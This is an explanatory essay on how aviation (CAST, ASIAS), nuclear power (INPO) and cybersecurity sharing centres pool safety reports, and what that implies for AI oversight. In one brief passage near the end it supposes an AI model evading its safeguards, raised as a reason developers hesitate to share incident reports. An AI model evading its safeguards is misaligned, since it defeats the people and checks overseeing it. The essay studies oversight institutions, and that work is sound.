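Ranking risks by a single number, such as deaths, makes it easier to agree on priorities but can miss other harms. Turbulence had killed only four people in 50 years, but it caused the largest share of serious injuries, especially among flight attendants. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up a turbulence team despite the low number of deaths.

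### Protecting what airlines report

CAST's members must get the owner's consent before passing on sensitive data. Since 2007, a shared system called ASIAS has combined airlines' voluntary safety reports with government data. By 2018 its contributors, including 46 scheduled airlines, accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

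Analysts used ASIAS to find a fault in terrain warning systems, which sometimes instructed pilots to climb when they were in no danger. Pilots were learning to ignore the warnings. A single airline looking at its own cases might have attributed them to a few faulty units. CAST developed two fixes, and reports of false warnings fell.

In October 2026, the FAA exempted most information that companies volunteer to CAST and its sister groups from freedom of information requests. The protection doesn't cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). RASG-PA's model agreement bars participants from using one another's information for commercial, punitive or litigation purposes, and commits them to work on solutions.

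AI forums could use similar rules to keep companies' reports confidential and still act on them. FAA inspectors check whether every airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS have identified, and they can step up surveillance of any that hasn't. This lets them act on a problem without having to punish the airline that reported it. A financial supervisor could likewise learn in confidence that a supplier's update had caused wrongful loan refusals, then ask all banks how they test updates.

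The system has worked less well for inspectors. The transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2021) found that they had no access to national trends in the confidential data, which could have improved their oversight. It also found that the FAA had no robust way to prioritise requests for analysis.

### Did the risk really fall by 83%?

The FAA says that fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The same figure appears in NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage*, which takes it from an airline association's nomination of CAST for an award. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so the figure can't be a simple comparison of deaths in those two years. CAST itself estimated a 73% reduction by late 2007, but its measurement team got that by modelling how well the fixes should work.

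*Airlines as Baseball Players*, by the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, provides a more independent check. Barnett calculated that the chance of dying on a randomly chosen US flight fell by 85% between 1994–96 and 2007–09. But the government had set its safety goal after an unusually bad run of crashes, so some of that fall was probably a return to normal luck.

To reduce the effect of luck, Barnett and three students examined about 5,000 accidents and incidents. They gave each one the average death toll of similar events instead of its actual toll. If one runway near miss in 100 typically ended in the loss of a full aircraft, seven near misses would count as 0.07 of a crash, even if nobody was hurt.

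| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US death risk per flight | 1 in 3.6 million (1994–96) | 1 in 24 million (2007–09) | 85% |
| US death risk, adjusted for luck | 1 in 6.3 million (1995) | 1 in 14.8 million (2007) | 57% |
| Worldwide passenger death risk | 1 in 1.3 million (1988–97) | 1 in 2.7 million (1998–2007) | 52% |
| Aircraft destroyed per million flights, worldwide | About 1.4 (1988–97) | 0.81 (2008) | 42% |

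The worldwide death risks come from the Flight Safety Foundation, and the last row combines Bozin's figure with one from IATA (2009), the international airline association. Werfelman (2024) reports that the worldwide risk has roughly halved every decade for 50 years. At that rate, the risk falls by about 56% in 12 years, almost exactly the luck-adjusted American improvement from 1995 to 2007, so on this comparison CAST might have added nothing.

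The timing gives more support to CAST. Barnett's adjusted risk was no better in 1999, at 1 in 5.8 million, than in 1995. It then fell by 61% in eight years, compared with the 43% expected from the long-run trend. CAST's first projects date from about the start of that period. The rest of the world also isn't a clean comparison group, because China and other countries adopted many of CAST's fixes. But Barnett published estimates for only four years, and says they required judgement calls.

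New technology is the strongest rival explanation. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working terrain warning system had ever flown into the ground under its crew's control. CAST promoted these systems, but engineers had invented them and the FAA made them compulsory. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. CAST probably sped up some improvements, but nobody can say what share of the 83% it caused.

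### The collision that the ranking missed

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Less than two years earlier, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) had ranked 14 types of accident, and midair collision wasn't among them. The ranking covered past accidents, and US airlines had had no such collision in that period. Barnett had seen the danger of relying on past accidents. He found no midair collisions involving scheduled US flights from 1994 to 2008, but 65 critical near collisions.

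People at the airport had also seen the danger. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so it would have had to correct its own system. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists among the safety issues that the FAA and the army did not proactively share and analyze data. In November 2026, AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that safety gaps remained in the airspace around the airport.

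### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Nine months later, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to watch how a plant works, compare it with INPO's standards and report privately to the company's managers.

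Competitors accepted this scrutiny because another accident could have turned the public and politicians against every plant. The US nuclear regulator's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says companies committed themselves because they recognised that any one of them could affect all the others. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

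Companies also had a financial reason to take the reviews seriously. Under US law, all reactor owners have to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a critic of the regulator, argues that this law had made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. In 1979 owners would have paid at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of losing the whole industry was probably the bigger motive at first.

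Peer pressure also needed a regulator's backing. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the company much harder, and the company's top managers left.

In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the industry's trade body, NEI, points to steady improvement since the accident. American reactors did become far more reliable, producing less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% since the early 2000s. But the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and the industry's ownership later changed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that market deregulation and consolidation were associated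 with a 10% rise in reactors' operating performance.

The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that the risk is low. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. With no meltdowns in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 3/4,500, or one in 1,500 reactor-years (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years. INPO therefore needs indirect measures, such as unplanned shutdowns, but these can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

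### Cybersecurity centres and their silent members

In 1998, a US presidential directive encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and the financial industry opened one the next year. A member that finds malicious software or a hostile internet address can report it to the centre, which can pass on the warning without naming the member. Warnings carry labels showing how widely recipients may share them. A bank can block the address within minutes, without waiting to learn who is behind the attack.

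A member gets these warnings whether or not it contributes any. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), a theoretical paper, that sharing can give companies the same security for less money, but each is tempted to take information and offer none. The US homeland security department had roughly this problem with an automated exchange it opened in 2016. Two years later, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, although well over 100 had signed up.

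Volunteers haven't solved the problem either. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) studied a group of more than 4,000 people who shared warnings of online attacks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The group's list of dangerous websites mostly repeated what commercial sources already had. It added more when the group kept to its subject. Existing detection systems had already detected only 25% of the Covid-related sites when the group listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. This suggests that a group with a narrow focus can be more useful than a large general one.

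Legal protection doesn't seem to be enough to make companies share warnings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from lawsuits over warnings they shared properly, and restricted regulators' use of those warnings against them. Few companies contributed to the automated exchange, even though the law was in force before it opened. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of shared warnings had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped supplying them. These figures don't cover sharing through industry centres, which the law may still have encouraged, or measure how many break-ins the warnings prevented.

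### Which conditions AI meets

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear measure of harm | Deaths per flight | Unplanned shutdowns; meltdowns are too rare to count | None agreed | For some uses, such as lending |
| Common exposure to one firm's accident | Fairly strong | Very strong | Partial: the same attackers | Strong among users of one model, weaker among developers |
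| Protected reporting | Yes, except for misconduct | Private peer reviews | Yes, by law | Mostly promises within each forum |
| Regulator able to act | Can ground an airline | Can shut a reactor | Varies by sector | Often over the user, seldom over the developer |

**Measuring harm** is easiest where AI makes decisions that someone can check. Banks could adapt Barnett's method. If one untested model update in 50 has led to wrongful refusals, affecting 400 people each time, every untested update would count as 400/50 = 8 expected wrongful refusals, whether or not it harmed anyone. A group of banks could then see its risk falling before it had enough real cases to show a trend. But a new model may fail more or less often than the old one, so the banks would have to keep re-estimating the rate. The method is of little use for diffuse harms, such as a chatbot's influence on people's politics,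 because nobody can agree on what counts as one case.

AI developers are less exposed to one another's failures than nuclear operators are. A disaster might bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller failure could send customers to a competitor. A developer that explains why a model evaded its safeguards may also reveal how it trained the model, which is something developers compete on, whereas an airline can describe a bad landing without revealing much about its business. Developers exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but without a regulator that can check whether they act on them.

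The most common objection to copying aviation is that it is too slow, and CAST was slow. It created its turbulence team in late 1999, and the resulting projects didn't start until 2003. A language model would have been replaced several times by then. CAST's fixes were still useful despite the delay because aircraft last for decades.

However, fixes can spread faster in AI than in aviation. Airlines had to retrain pilots and refit aircraft one by one, while a developer can often correct a hosted model for all its users in a day. The analysis would take longer, but regulators could shorten it by studying failures that recur across models, such as untested updates or staff who trust the output too much. These failures arise from how organisations use AI and change more slowly than the models do.

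The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that there is "no perfect analogue for AI" and that many AI risks depend on how people use a system in a particular setting. This is a good reason not to build one CAST for all AI, but a much weaker objection to building one for a group of banks that use similar lending models, share suppliers and already answer to a regulator. The banks should start by pooling reports of near misses as well as confirmed harm.

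Governments could try to give AI developers the common exposure that nuclear operators had, by making them all contribute when one company's model causes damage beyond its insurance. Developers would then have a financial reason to inspect one another. But careful developers would pay for damage caused by careless ones, and the largest companies could use the inspections to keep out new competitors. Someone would also have to determine which losses a model had caused, which is far harder than identifying the reactor responsible for a nuclear accident.
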